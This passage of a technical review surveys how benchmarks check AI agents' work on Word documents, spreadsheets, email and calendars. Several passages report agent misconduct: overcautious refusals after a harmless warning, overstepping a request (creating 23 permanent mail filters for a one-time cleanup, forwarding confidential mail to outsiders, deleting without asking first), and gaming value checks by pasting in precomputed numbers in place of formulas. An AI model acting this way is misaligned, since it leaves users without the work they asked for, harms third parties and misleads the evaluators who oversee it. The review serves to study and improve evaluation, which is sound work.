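Park and colleagues collected such judgements for 303 documents that agents had produced. Three people judged each document in Word, next to the original and without seeing any automated verdict. They were told to accept any valid way of carrying out the request, and they could open the reference document if they got stuck. Excluding 41 unreadable or malformed files and four documents without a majority verdict left 258 documents. A majority of the judges passed 167 of these and failed 91.

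The study then compared the results of five automatic checkers with these verdicts. A checker's precision is the share of documents it passed that the human majority also passed.

| Checker | False positives (of 91) | False negatives (of 167) | Precision | Documents passed (of 258) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object model (WordEval's own) | 5 (5.5%) | 28 (16.8%) | 96.5% | 55.8% |
| Word's revision comparison | 2 (2.2%) | 100 (59.9%) | 97.1% | 26.7% |
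| Image similarity, at least 0.99 | 41 (45.1%) | 27 (16.2%) | 77.3% | 70.2% |
| Image similarity, at least 0.999 | 7 (7.7%) | 46 (27.5%) | 94.5% | 49.6% |
| Agent judge | 11 (12.1%) | 20 (12.0%) | 93.0% | 61.2% |

The *object-model* checker wrongly rejects about one correct document in six, most likely because it requires the property values that Word's own command produced, while the human judges accepted other routes to the same result. Its five false positives probably reflect the limited list of properties it checks, since it misses errors in any other property.

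*Revision comparison* uses the Word feature that marks the changes between two versions of a document. It covers the whole document, so it passes very little bad work. But it flags differences that don't matter. It reported every SmartArt diagram as one shape deleted and another inserted, whether or not the edit was right, and so rejected all 13 SmartArt documents that the human majority had passed. The other 87 false negatives suggest that this strictness is a problem well beyond SmartArt.

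*Image similarity* compares pictures of the pages. The measure here is SSIM, short for structural similarity. It divides the two pictures into small overlapping windows and gives each matching pair the score

(2μ₁μ₂ + *c*)(2σ₁₂ + *d*) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + *c*)(σ₁² + σ₂² + *d*)),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average brightness of the two windows, σ₁² and σ₂² their variances, σ₁₂ the covariance between them, and *c* and *d* small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1, and the result for the page is the average over all windows.

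Most of a page is blank paper or unchanged text, so a small but important mistake barely lowers that average. If 99.5% of the windows are identical and the rest score 0.2, the page scores 0.996, which passes at 0.99 and fails at 0.999. The looser threshold therefore let through 41 of the 91 failed documents. The stricter one stopped most of them but rejected more good work, because harmless differences also change the picture. For example, one extra line near the top of a page can shift everything below it.

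No threshold solves the problem of the typed bullets, because two pages with identical pixels have a similarity of exactly 1, even if Word would treat their text differently. In one task about page numbers in a header, the agent's document passed even at a threshold of 0.999, but most human reviewers failed it and the object-model checker found the wrong header style. Replacing the formula with a model that is given images of the pages may not help much. When Ding and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 screenshots of two versions of a document and a checklist of possible changes, it found only about 35% of the formatting changes.

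The *agent judge* was GPT-6 Astra, running in Codex with tools for inspecting documents. It received the instruction, the original document and the agent's version, but not the reference. It could therefore accept a correct edit that differed from the reference, which probably explains why it had the fewest false negatives. But it had no fixed list of properties to check, and it passed 11 bad documents, compared with five for the object-model checker. It made 31 errors in total and the object-model checker made 33, so on this evidence neither is clearly more accurate.

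Two features of the comparison probably favour the object-model checker. First, the judges' instructions said that a flat picture hides the difference between a real footnote and a typed superscript, so the human verdicts partly reflect WordEval's criteria for correctness. I still expect most people who have to maintain a document to agree with those criteria. Second, the comparison excludes the 41 bad files, which WordEval counts as failures. Some malformed files may still open and look fine, and if the judges would have passed any of those, the real false-negative rate is higher than 16.8%.

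### From the reported pass rate to the true one

The human majority passed 167 of the 258 documents, or 64.7%. The object-model checker passed 139 of those 167 and five of the others, for a total of 144, or 55.8%. Its errors lowered the pass rate by about nine percentage points.

With FNR for the false-negative rate and FPR for the false-positive rate, the relation between the true and the observed pass rate is again

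observed = true × (1 − FNR) + (1 − true) × FPR.

Here that gives 0.647 × 0.832 + 0.353 × 0.055 = 0.558. Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

observed = FPR + true × (1 − FNR − FPR),

and solving for the true rate gives

true = (observed − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this correction, from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, to language models that grade answers. They also derive the true pass rate at which the two kinds of error cancel out, FPR / (FPR + FNR), which is about 25% with WordEval's figures. The checker overstates an agent's pass rate when the true rate is below that point and understates it when the true rate is above.

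The correction raises GPT-5.6's reported score from 66.7% to about 79%. It also adds uncertainty, because the error rates come from only 258 documents. With the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use, the 95% margin is about ±7.5 points, roughly twice the margin on the uncorrected score.

For Opus 5, the correction turns 87.1% into 105%, which is impossible. With a false-negative rate of 16.8%, even a perfect agent would score only 83.2%. Chance could explain some of this, because 28 errors in 167 documents are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 23%, and at 12% a perfect agent would score 88%. The error rates apply only to documents that Word can open, so a fair comparison leaves out the cases with no document. Without those cases, Opus 5 passed 90.5% and Gemini 3.8 Flash about 97%, both above 88%. The checker must therefore have rejected a smaller share of their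 correct work than of the correct documents among the 258.

A checker's false-negative rate can vary between agents because it is an average over many kinds of edit. If a checker is too strict about equations but accurate about paragraphs, its error rate for an agent depends on how many equations that agent gets right. The rate also depends on how the agent edits. An agent that edits through Word tends to produce the same internal structure as the reference document, while one that writes its own XML may produce an equally good document with a different structure. Changing the tasks, say from bare synthetic pages to real contracts, could also shift the rate.

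The correction assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the work is correct. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when that assumption fails. Language models acted as judges, grading exam answers from two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Fiedler measured each judge's quality as 1 − FNR − FPR, the divisor in the formula above, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Correcting both models' biology scores with one set of error rates produced a confident estimate that the weaker model was ahead.

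For WordEval, the divisor is 0.78, so a mismatch causes less error than it would with a divisor near zero. It could still change the order of systems as close as Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, which are one point apart. Correcting that comparison properly would require human verdicts on a sample of documents from each system.

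## Checking spreadsheets

A spreadsheet cell can have a formula, the formula's last calculated result, and a format that controls how the result looks. If D5 contains `=C5/B5`, the stored result might be 0.1349, which a whole-percentage format displays as 13%. Any of the three can be wrong while the others look fine. The formula may divide by the wrong cell and happen to give a similar number. The stored result may be out of date because someone changed B5 with a tool that doesn't recalculate formulas. The wrong format may display 9 December 2025 as 46000, Excel's number for that day.

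The best-known spreadsheet benchmarks check the agent's results. This is reasonable when the user just wants an answer, but it is a weak test of whether the workbook will keep working.

### Formulas without results

Many agents edit workbooks with the Python library openpyxl, which can't calculate formulas. When it writes a formula, the cell's XML gets an `f` element containing the formula but no `v` element, which would hold the result. A checker that reads the cell's value therefore finds nothing, even if the formula is correct. The user would probably never notice, because Excel normally fills in the missing results when it opens the file. A script in *SkillFlow* (2026), a benchmark of agents that build up reusable skills, deals with this problem.

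The remedy is to recalculate the workbook before checking it. *SheetAlign* (2026), a method for training spreadsheet agents, recalculates in Microsoft Excel and then compares the target cells with a reference workbook. The comparison rounds numbers to two decimal places, converts dates to Excel's day numbers, and treats empty cells and empty text as equal. Rounding prevents trivial differences from counting as errors, but it is coarse for percentages. Growth rates of 12.6% and 13.4%, stored as 0.126 and 0.134, both become 0.13.

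The results also depend on which program recalculates the spreadsheet. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) describes a financial model with a deliberate loop, of the kind where interest depends on debt, debt on cash flow, and cash flow on interest. Excel can resolve such a loop by recalculating until the numbers stop changing. An agent that used LibreOffice got 1,044 #VALUE! errors across 1,782 formulas.

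Some developers avoid the blank cells by changing what the agent writes. *HybridCUA* (2026), which trains agents to combine the mouse with the command line, includes instructions to write plain values instead of formulas, because openpyxl doesn't calculate formula results. A checker that reads values will pass these cells, but the user gets numbers that don't update when the data changes. The instructions in *Skill Transfer* (2026) are better for the user because they require formulas wherever the workbook should update, followed by recalculation, and allow typed values if the user explicitly asks for them.

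The SkillFlow script instead calculates the results in Python and inserts them into the file next to the formulas. The checker then finds a value that didn't come from the formula and may differ from the formula's result. Recalculating the file exposes any difference because it replaces the inserted numbers.

### Several workbooks for one question

A solution can give the right values in one workbook and fail when the data changes. *SpreadsheetBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests each solution on several workbooks to catch this. It has 912 questions from four Excel forums and 2,729 test workbooks, about three per question. One workbook holds the data from the forum post, and annotators made two more by changing that data to cover awkward cases, such as cells that should contain a zero but are empty. The model writes one program per question, and the benchmark runs it on each of that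 question's workbooks.

The instruction also says where the answer has to go, for example in D2:D6. Without this, a correct answer in another column would fail.

Ma and colleagues calculate a lenient score, which they call soft, and a strict one, which they call hard. If question *i* has *n*ᵢ test workbooks and the program gets *c*ᵢ of them right, then over *N* questions

lenient score = (1/*N*) × Σ *c*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ

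strict score = (1/*N*) × (number of questions with *c*ᵢ = *n*ᵢ).

A program that gets two out of three workbooks right scores 0.67 on the lenient measure and 0 on the strict one. GPT-4o scored 18.4% and 15.0%, respectively. Four Excel experts scored 71.3% and 62.0% on a sample of 50 questions, for which they had to write formulas or macros.

The extra workbooks test the program rather than the workbook the user keeps. For example, a Python script that adds up a column and writes the total as a plain number passes on all three files because it runs again on each one. But none of the totals will update when someone later edits the data.

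Scores have risen a great deal since 2024. In September 2025, Microsoft reported 57.2% for Agent Mode in Excel, from its own run on the full set. An earlier Copilot in Excel had scored 20% when Ma and colleagues tested it on about 5% of the questions. In October 2025, Shortcut (2025), which makes a spreadsheet agent, listed itself first with 59.25%. Google has since reported 70.48% for Gemini in Sheets. The highest figure for the full set is 73.46%, which the June 2026 news item *WPS AI Excel Agent tops the SpreadsheetBench leaderboard, surpassing Microsoft and OpenAI* (GMT8 Press, 2026) reports for the Chinese office suite WPS.

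The evidence for that item's claim that WPS has passed the human experts is thin. The human score comes from only 50 questions, so its margin of error is roughly 12 points either way. The project website of Ma and colleagues also describes the leaderboard score only as overall accuracy, so it is unclear whether to compare it with 71.3% or 62.0%.

Vendors report higher scores on a smaller set of 400 tasks, which the leaderboard calls verified. Sigurðarson (2026) reports 91.25% for the company GRID's agent in *An agent with a spreadsheet engine beats one without*. The score in the title of GPT for Work's *We participated in SpreadsheetBench and scored 92.5%* is probably for the same set. If so, the best systems already score above 90% on it, which leaves little room to tell them apart.

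### A typed total and a calculated one

Suppose cells B2, B3 and B4 contain 100, 250 and 150, and the user asks for the total in B5. The table shows four things an agent might put in B5, and what the cell displays after someone changes one input and recalculates. The correct total is 500 at the start, 550 if only B3 changes, to 300, and 520 if only B4 changes, to 170.

| Contents of B5 | At the start | B3 becomes 300 | B4 becomes 170 | Same text as the reference formula? |
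|---|---|---|---|---|
| `=SUM(B2:B4)` | 500 | 550 | 520 | Yes |
| `=B2+B3+B4` | 500 | 550 | 520 | No |
| `500` | 500 | 500 (wrong) | 500 (wrong) | No |
| `=SUM(B2:B3)+150` | 500 | 550 | 500 (wrong) | No |

A value check passes all four. Testing whether B5 contains any formula would catch the typed 500 but not the last row, where the agent typed one input's value into the formula. Changing only B3 would miss that fault too, so a good test changes every input, which it can do all at once. If the inputs become 107, 263 and 171, the correct total is 541, the typed total is still 500, and the last formula gives 520.

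The full procedure is to copy the agent's workbook and the reference workbook, make the same changes to the inputs in both copies, recalculate, and compare the results. This works only if the reference contains working formulas and the script can locate the input cells in the agent's workbook. Locating them is easy when the agent fills gaps in an existing sheet and much harder when it designs the workbook itself.

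The choice of new input values also affects which errors a test can detect. *Spreadsheet Modeling Experiments Using GPTs on Small Problem Statements* (2026) warns that setting all inputs to 0 or 1 can reveal some errors but can't establish that a model is accurate. For example, with a price of 1 and a quantity of 1, multiplying and dividing give the same result. If a discount starts at orders of 1,000, a test that uses only smaller orders can't show whether the discount is calculated correctly.

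A checker is too strict if it accepts only one formula. Comparing the text of B5 with `=SUM(B2:B4)` would reject `=B2+B3+B4`, although both give the same total when the cells contain numbers. The problem is worse for lookups, because Excel has several functions that can find the same entry in a table. It is safer to compare results after changing the inputs, and to test for a specific function only if the user asked for it.

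However, two formulas can give the same result after some changes to a workbook and different results after others. If the user inserts a row between B3 and B4, a SUM range spanning those cells expands to include it, but a formula that adds the cells individually doesn't. If someone types "n/a" into B3, SUM skips it, while the addition formula returns an error. Yen and colleagues give a more serious case, a mortgage task whose reference solution works through 180 months with 8,006 formulas. The agents used Excel's PMT function, which calculates a level payment directly and works only if the interest rate is fixed. The right test therefore depends on which changes the user could reasonably expect the workbook to handle.

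Reading the formula still helps because it can show why a result is wrong. *DUET* (2026) trains a grading model alongside the agent it grades. The grading instructions it produced for SpreadsheetBench require both the formula's text and its result.

### Hundreds of cells at once

*SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) moves from forum questions to business workbooks with an average of 11.8 sheets. Finance professionals built complete workbooks and then removed parts, planted errors, or wrote a request for a chart. The checker compares the starting workbook with the finished one to find the target cells, the cells the agent has to change. It reports the share of target cells with the right value. It also reports the share of tasks in which every cell matches the finished workbook, including cells that should have stayed the same.

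These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the eight models in the paper:

| Type of task | Tasks | Cells to change (average) | Target cells right | Tasks entirely right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial modelling | 100 | 1,165 | 89.7% | 34.0% |
| Debugging | 100 | 657 | 50.4% | 12.0% |
| Filling in a template | 97 | 66 | 92.0% | 52.6% |
| Charts and pivot tables | 24 | 88 | – | 62.5% |
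| **All** | **321** | **594** | **77.2%** | **34.9%** |

The financial-modelling row shows that errors cluster in spreadsheets. A third of the workbooks were perfect, although only 89.7% of cells were right overall. If errors were independent, practically no workbook with 1,165 cells would be perfect at that rate. One reason for the clustering is that a single bad formula spoils every cell that depends on it. The share of cells right is therefore a poor measure of how many separate mistakes the agent made. These scores date from March 2026, and newer models would probably do better.

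Two professionals who had not worked on a task attempted it without seeing the solution, and the task stayed in the benchmark only after their answers agreed with the solution. About 80 of some 400 candidate tasks did not qualify. This is good evidence that the tasks are solvable and that most have one expected answer. According to the project website, 97 of the 321 tasks are synthetic. These are probably the template tasks, which also number 97.

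*SpreadsheetBench 2* acknowledges that requiring an exact match may reject equivalent solutions. For example, an agent that adds a helper column for intermediate steps changes cells that should have stayed empty. In one task, Opus 4.6 calculated a debt-to-equity ratio of 0.459 where the reference had 0.227, because it counted short-term as well as long-term borrowing. The paper treats this as an error, but analysts define the ratio in more than one way, so marking the answer wrong is fair only if the workbook makes clear which definition it uses.

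### Building a financial model from a request

MBABench, which Yen and colleagues at Columbia Business School and Reutlingen University introduced in May 2026, requires the agent to produce a complete workbook. Its roughly 200 tasks come from two financial-modelling competitions and a training course for analysts. In one, the agent receives a PDF about the purchase of a fictional company, Macrohard. It has to build linked statements of profit, assets and cash, and calculate the investor's return over ten years. In practice, managers would then try other growth rates and prices, so a correct return is of limited use to them if the workbook can't recalculate.

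Value checks miss faults that leave the answers intact, so a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judges each workbook against a reference solution on criteria for accuracy, formulas and format. It caught some of these faults. In a trading simulation of more than 1,000 rows, Claude had pasted in correct numbers that it calculated elsewhere. In another task, Claude added up the wrong four quarters, but the quarterly figures were so close together that the answer still matched the expected one.

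To validate the judge, finance experts graded 24 workbooks from three agents on 17 criteria each, for 408 verdicts in total. The judge agreed with 92% of them. It disagreed with the experts on three of the 24 workbooks about whether the agent had typed in values that it should have calculated. The experts also planted errors in correct workbooks. The judge found all five cases of typed values but missed both cases of a reference that shifts when someone copies the formula. Twenty-four workbooks from eight tasks is a small sample, and the best agents on the leaderboard are newer than the three in the sample.

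The best weighted score was 92.4 out of 100 on easy tasks, which need no deep financial knowledge. It was 72.6 on medium-hard tasks, which a recent graduate couldn't do without help.

*MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) followed in October with 101 new tasks and a stricter rule for passing. Each task has questions with known answers, and the agent fails the task if any answer is wrong, missing or typed in as a number rather than calculated with a formula. Differences in rounding and display format are allowed, but an answer in thousands is wrong if the task asks for millions. The workbook must also meet nearly all the applicable criteria from a list of 129 quality criteria.

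The top agent, Codex with GPT-6 Astra, passed 16% of the tasks. Wrong answers only partly explain the low pass rate, since the most accurate agent got every answer right on 59% of the tasks of medium difficulty or above. One task requires a daily ten-year forecast for a company and answers to 130 questions about the results. Claude Fable 5.1, working in Claude Cowork, was the only agent to answer all 130 correctly. It still failed the task because it had typed the dates and the ten-year period into the forecast model, which broke when key inputs changed substantially.

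Predefined rules decide 20 of the criteria, and GPT-5.6 Sol judges the other 109. Its verdicts matched those of experts 96.4% of the time on 12 workbooks. It missed 11.1% of the real violations and reported a violation in 1.82% of cases where there was none. At that second rate, a perfect workbook would have a 13.5% chance of being judged free of violations on all 109 criteria (0.9818 to the power of 109, assuming independent errors). The pass rule therefore tolerates a few violations, which raises a perfect workbook's chance of passing to 94.6%. Because the judge misses real violations more often than it reports false ones, Poeltl and colleagues describe the pass rates as upper bounds.

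### Charts, layout and errors on other sheets

GPT for Work points out that SpreadsheetBench doesn't measure charts, pivot tables or conditional formatting, which many GPT for Work users need. A pivot table summarizes data and lets the user regroup it. Because openpyxl can't create a real pivot table, HybridCUA's instructions suggest a fixed table of sums when a task requires only the summarized values. The fixed table has the same numbers, but the user can't regroup them.

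Conditional formatting has the same weakness as the typed total. An agent can colour today's overdue invoices red by hand, and the sheet will look right, but the colours won't update when more invoices become overdue. A script can catch this by looking for the formatting rule in the file.

*SpreadsheetBench 2* checks charts by giving a model a picture of each chart and a list of criteria to judge it against. The list for one valuation chart has 24 criteria, including the order of the bars, an axis from $15 to $65, and the exact ends of each bar. On 806 of these judgments about Opus 4.6's charts, the model agreed with human reviewers 90.9% of the time, and a majority vote of three models agreed 94.5% of the time. The chart scores in the paper's main results fit the rule on the project website, where a chart passes if it meets more than 70% of its criteria. Every model's score is a whole number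 of charts out of 24, such as 15 for Opus 4.6's 62.5%. The paper describes the score as the average share of criteria met, which doesn't fit these figures.

A value check also doesn't detect layout problems. Yen and colleagues found that Claude's web version often made columns very narrow. Excel shows a row of # signs when a number doesn't fit its column, so a stored value can be correct but unreadable to the user.

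Checking only the answer cells also misses damage elsewhere in the workbook. In a banking model from *SpreadsheetBench 2*, Opus 4.6 filled in cells that other formulas needed to be empty, and one of those formulas then returned #VALUE!. A script can recalculate the whole workbook and search every sheet for such errors with little effort. The workbook's own warnings are less reliable. Poeltl and colleagues describe a summary cell, built by Grok 4.6, that shows "OK" unless a check on the sheet returns "FAIL". A broken check returns #VALUE! instead, so the summary cell still shows "OK".

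## Checking email and calendar tasks

A spreadsheet task usually leaves its result in one file. An email task can leave it in a sent message, a folder, a filter and a calendar entry, which mail programs store separately. A checker has to look in the right place for each part of the request, and each place has its blind spots:

| Request | Evidence | What a simple check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a client | A new sent message with the right recipients, subject and text | A second copy, or an extra recipient |
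| Prepare an answer without sending it | A saved draft or an open message window | That the agent also sent the message |
| File messages in a folder | The folder that now holds each message | Messages that belonged there but stayed behind |
| Sort future mail | The filter's conditions and actions | A filter that also catches other mail |
| Flag urgent messages | The flag on each message | Flags on messages that aren't urgent |
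| Arrange a meeting | A calendar entry with its start, end, time zone and guests | A clash with another meeting |

A log of the agent's changes includes steps that can't be seen in the final state. If an agent invites six people to the wrong meeting and then deletes the meeting, it no longer appears in the calendar, but the log records both steps.

### Reading a real mail program

OS-Omni's tasks use real mail programs, including Thunderbird on desktops and K-9 Mail on Android phones. Shen and colleagues check different evidence depending on the task. On Ubuntu, their checkers, much like OSWorld's, read Thunderbird's preference files, filter definitions and databases, or use the accessibility tree when a message should stay open and unsent. On Windows and macOS, scripts look up saved messages, folders, filters, contacts and events.

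When a task is to write an email without sending it, a thorough check confirms that the open window has the right recipient and text and that the sent folder has nothing new. Checking only the sent folder would pass an agent that did nothing, and checking only the open window would pass one that sent the message and then opened a copy.

For calendar tasks on the iPhone, the checker reads the phone's calendar database, looks for events that must or must not be there, and checks their times, places and notes. It first converts the times to the task's time zone. Otherwise, it could reject a correct entry, since 10:00 in Berlin is 08:00 UTC in summer.

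In one macOS task, the agent has to send three emails about a club's progress to the same address. Their subjects and opening lines are deliberately similar, and the agent must send each one once, in a given order, with every blank line intact. Exact comparison is fair because the task supplies the text, though few people write email from supplied text. When a script can't cover every result a user would accept, reviewers examine the screenshots, actions and final files, and record their reasons if they overrule the script.

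In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average success rate on OS-Omni, 68.5%, compared with 77.3% for people. The best agent on the iPhone tasks scored 41.7%. OS-Omni has no separate score for email or calendar tasks, so these figures are weak evidence of how well agents handle email.

### Comparing the records before and after

A simulated service makes checking easier because the benchmark can copy the service's whole database before and after the run. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) does this with replicas of four workplace services, including Google Calendar. Its checker matches records in the two copies by identifier and sorts the differences into additions, deletions and modifications.

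In one of the 60 calendar tasks, the user asks the agent to create a calendar called "Cosmic Voyagers HQ", give a colleague write access to it, schedule a watch party on Saturday at midnight, add a second event when another colleague is free, and remove a cancelled event. Each of these changes should appear in the list of differences. Any other difference fails the task, unless it affects only fields that the checker ignores, such as the time of the last update. This rule detects mistakes such as deleting a neighbouring event or adding an extra calendar, even if the task's author did not anticipate them.

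Checkers for email tasks need more exceptions because looking at a mailbox can change it. In the simulated inbox of *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), listing messages marks them as read, so a checker that allowed no unexplained changes would fail any agent that looked for the right message.

### How EmailBench reaches a verdict

EmailBench checks task completion with scripts and a model judge. Its 206 tasks fall into 16 categories, from reading messages to setting up filters. Singh and colleagues drew on counts of what people had asked a prototype Outlook agent to do when choosing topics. The invented mailbox is set at the energy company Enron in October 2001 and belongs to Vince Kaminski, the company's head of research.

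There are 258 scripted checks, of four kinds:

| What the script tests | Checks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's answer contains a given string | 123 | 47.7% |
| The final records or the log meet some condition | 101 | 39.1% |
| An item, such as a folder, exists | 32 | 12.4% |
| A sent message has the right details | 2 | 0.8% |

Nearly half of the scripted checks test only the agent's reply to the user, not the state of the mailbox. This is reasonable when the task is to answer a question, such as how many messages are unread, but the reply is weak evidence that the agent changed anything.

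The other component is a set of 211 rubrics. For each one, the judge receives the request, the agent's final answer and a list of its function calls, and returns a score from 0 to 1. The list includes only the first 100 characters of each call's arguments and the first 200 of its result. If an agent moves twenty messages in one call, the list may not show which ones.

Let *s*₁ be the weighted average of a task's scripted checks and *s*₂ that of its rubrics. The task's score is

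*s* = ½*s*₁ + ½*s*₂.

If a task has only one kind of check, the score comes entirely from that kind. The agent passes if *s* is at least 0.5 and it passes every check marked critical. A critical rubric is passed if it scores at least 0.5.

### A new folder with nothing in it

Take the earlier case of an agent that creates a folder but moves no messages into it. Suppose the folder was meant for every message about Project Raptor. The judge sees that nothing moved and gives the rubric 0. The verdict now depends on how the author set up the checks:

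| Checks | Scripts | Judge | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The folder exists; nothing is critical | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Pass (wrong) |
| The folder exists; the rubric is critical | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Fail |
| The folder exists and the messages are in it; nothing is critical | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | Fail |

In the first row, the agent gets half the total score for passing the existence check, which is exactly the pass mark. Marking that check as critical wouldn't change the result, because the agent passes it. The check marked as critical has to be one that tests the missing work.

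EmailBench has a harder version of this task, with a "Projects" folder and three subfolders, and marks all of its checks as critical. Four scripts check for the folder names, and a fifth checks for at least three moves. An agent could pass all five by creating the folders side by side and moving three unrelated messages, so the rubric has to catch any errors the scripts miss. In the recorded run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the task correctly. It created the subfolders inside "Projects", searched for each project and moved 6, 8 and 8 messages.

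Another task asks the agent to sort the inbox into three folders in a set order. Sonnet 4.5 passed all six scripted checks, two of which count moves without looking at where the messages went. But it ran out of steps before finishing, and in its final message it said it would continue getting the inbox messages. The judge gave it 0. Its total score was 0.5, and it failed only because of the critical rubric.

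The pass mark is also lenient because partly finished work can pass even a critical rubric. The judge's instructions define a score of 0.5 as partly satisfying the rubric, and that score is enough to pass any of the 43 tasks with no scripted check.

### Calls that work and tasks that don't

Singh and colleagues ran eight models on 3 and 4 May 2026. The table gives the share of tasks passed, the share of function calls that ran without an error, and the pass rates in two categories.

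| Model | All tasks | Calls without error | Folders (9 tasks) | Calendar writing (12 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.5% | 99.7% | 88.9% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 29.6% | 99.7% | 55.6% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 28.2% | 96.8% | 88.9% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning | 27.7% | 94.1% | 66.7% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.7% | 95.4% | 55.6% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 22.8% | 92.4% | 44.4% | 16.7% |
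| o3 | 22.3% | 95.8% | 44.4% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5 | 20.9% | 92.1% | 44.4% | 8.3% |

Only four of Sonnet 4.5's 1,170 calls failed, but it passed just 69 of the 206 tasks. A call succeeds if the mail service carries it out, whether or not it was the right thing to do. Moving the wrong message therefore counts as a success, and a search that misses half the relevant messages returns no error. An agent can also make only correct calls but stop before the task is finished. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 each failed 71 tasks without making a single call.

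Tasks that involved several areas, such as messages, calendar and to-do lists, were harder. Sonnet 4.5 passed 37.7% of tasks involving one area and 16.7% of those involving three.

The ranking is uncertain because each model had only one run. If the tasks are treated as a random sample, the 95% interval for Sonnet 4.5's pass rate is about 27% to 40%, not counting variation between runs. The model names are also only the labels on Microsoft's internal services, and the one labelled o3 ran on a service whose name refers to GPT-5. Several of these models date from 2025, so 33.5% is a poor guide to what agents could do with email by the end of 2026.

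### Faults that affect the scores

Some of the failures are the benchmark's fault. Singh and colleagues report these problems openly, and they push scores in both directions.

After the runs, the researchers flagged 54 tasks that the test setup didn't properly support. Thirty named a user other than Kaminski, although the agent always got Kaminski's mailbox. Nineteen involved project boards, for which the agents had no functions, and six needed functions for contact groups or the staff directory, which the agents also lacked (one task had two of these problems). Despite these problems, every model did better on the flagged tasks than on the rest. Sonnet 4.5 passed 48.1% of the flagged tasks and 28.3% of the others.

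This may be partly because some tasks can be completed just as well in the wrong person's mailbox. Lenient grading may also contribute, since 43% of the flagged tasks rely entirely on the judge, compared with 13% of the others. It is hard to tell whether the grading was lenient, because Singh and colleagues didn't compare the judge's verdicts with those of human experts. The judge also runs on the same service as the model labelled GPT-5, so it could have been biased towards its own output. GPT-5 still came last, so any such bias didn't help it much.

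Some scripted checks are impossible to pass with a sensible answer. One task asks which senders have more than half of their messages unread. The author wrote a search pattern meant to match any percentage, but the checker looks for the pattern's own characters, backslashes included. An answer containing "100.0%" therefore failed. Because the check is critical, even a perfect answer would fail the task. (The judge found that Sonnet 4.5's answer was wrong anyway.)

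The simulated mailbox also does not show agents the changes they make. When an agent moves messages, the log records the move, but listing the inbox still returns the original contents, so an agent that checks its work will conclude that the move failed. This may be partly why Sonnet 4.5 did not finish the inbox task. After its first moves, it went back to listing messages and created the same three folders again.

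The code that builds EmailBench's calendar drops fractions of an hour, so four of the 15 events have no duration, but some rubrics use the intended times. This makes the low calendar scores hard to interpret. In *Agent-Diff*, whose calendar tasks often require several changes, DeepSeek V3.2 averaged 87.5 out of 100. The two benchmarks' tasks and scoring differ too much for a direct comparison, but calendar work may be easier for agents than the EmailBench scores suggest.

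Oddly, Sonnet 4.5 passed 42.1% of the tasks that their writers rated as intermediate but only two of the 17 rated as basic. Missing functions and mismatched users can't explain this, because only one of the 54 tasks with these problems was basic. Until someone inspects those 17 tasks and their checks, it would be unwise to blame the agent for every failure in EmailBench.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

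A user can move a misfiled message back and can often recover a deleted one from the trash, but usually can't take back a sent message, because it is already in someone else's mailbox. If an agent sends a summary of staff salaries to a customer, the quality of the summary doesn't make up for the disclosure.

Averaging the checks can pass an email sent to the wrong person. If three equally weighted checks test the recipient, the subject and the text, that email can still score 0.67, which is above EmailBench's pass mark. The recipient check therefore has to be critical, so that failing it fails the task. It also has to cover the whole list, including people in copy. Checking only that the right person is on the list would pass a message that also went to the entire company.

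*ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, April 2026) gives harmful actions a negative score. It simulates Gmail, Google Calendar, Docs, Drive and Slack, and compares each database before and after the run. Of its 44 tasks, 24 test safety, including seven of the eight that use only Gmail. Some test whether the agent writes to the wrong people or forwards confidential material. Scores on the safety tasks run from −1 to 1. An agent that does nothing gets 0, and one that does irreversible harm scores below 0.

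The benchmark reports ordinary tasks and safety tasks separately. These results cover all five services and six models. The models ran in the agent program OpenClaw and had detailed instructions on how to use the services and avoid harm.

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Safety tasks completed safely | Safety tasks with a harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% | 50% | 23% |
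| GLM-5 | 60% | 48% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 48% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56% | 48% | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 41% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 39% | 26% | 23% |

A low rate of harm is useful only if the agent also completes its tasks. Without the detailed instructions, the same models did harm in at most 4% of runs, but they completed no more than 8% of the ordinary tasks. GPT-5.4's 7% is partly due to runs where it refused to act after seeing a harmless warning from the simulated service.

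The differences in harm are uncertain because there are only 24 safety tasks. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 8% to 40%. Li and colleagues designed the tasks to provoke mistakes, so ordinary office work would probably produce fewer.

A checker has to look beyond the message itself to catch some mistakes. Agents removed budget figures from an email but still sent it to outsiders who shouldn't have received it. When Opus 4.6 was asked for a one-time cleanup, it created at least 23 permanent Gmail filters, which would keep acting on new mail even if the inbox looked fine that day.

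Even a full comparison of databases can't show whether the user agreed to an action beforehand. *Lost in Context Compaction* has an inbox test in which the agent must wait for the user's permission before deleting anything, but the software doesn't enforce this. The final mailbox is the same whether or not the agent asked first, so the only way to check is to see whether the user's permission comes before the deletion in the trajectory.

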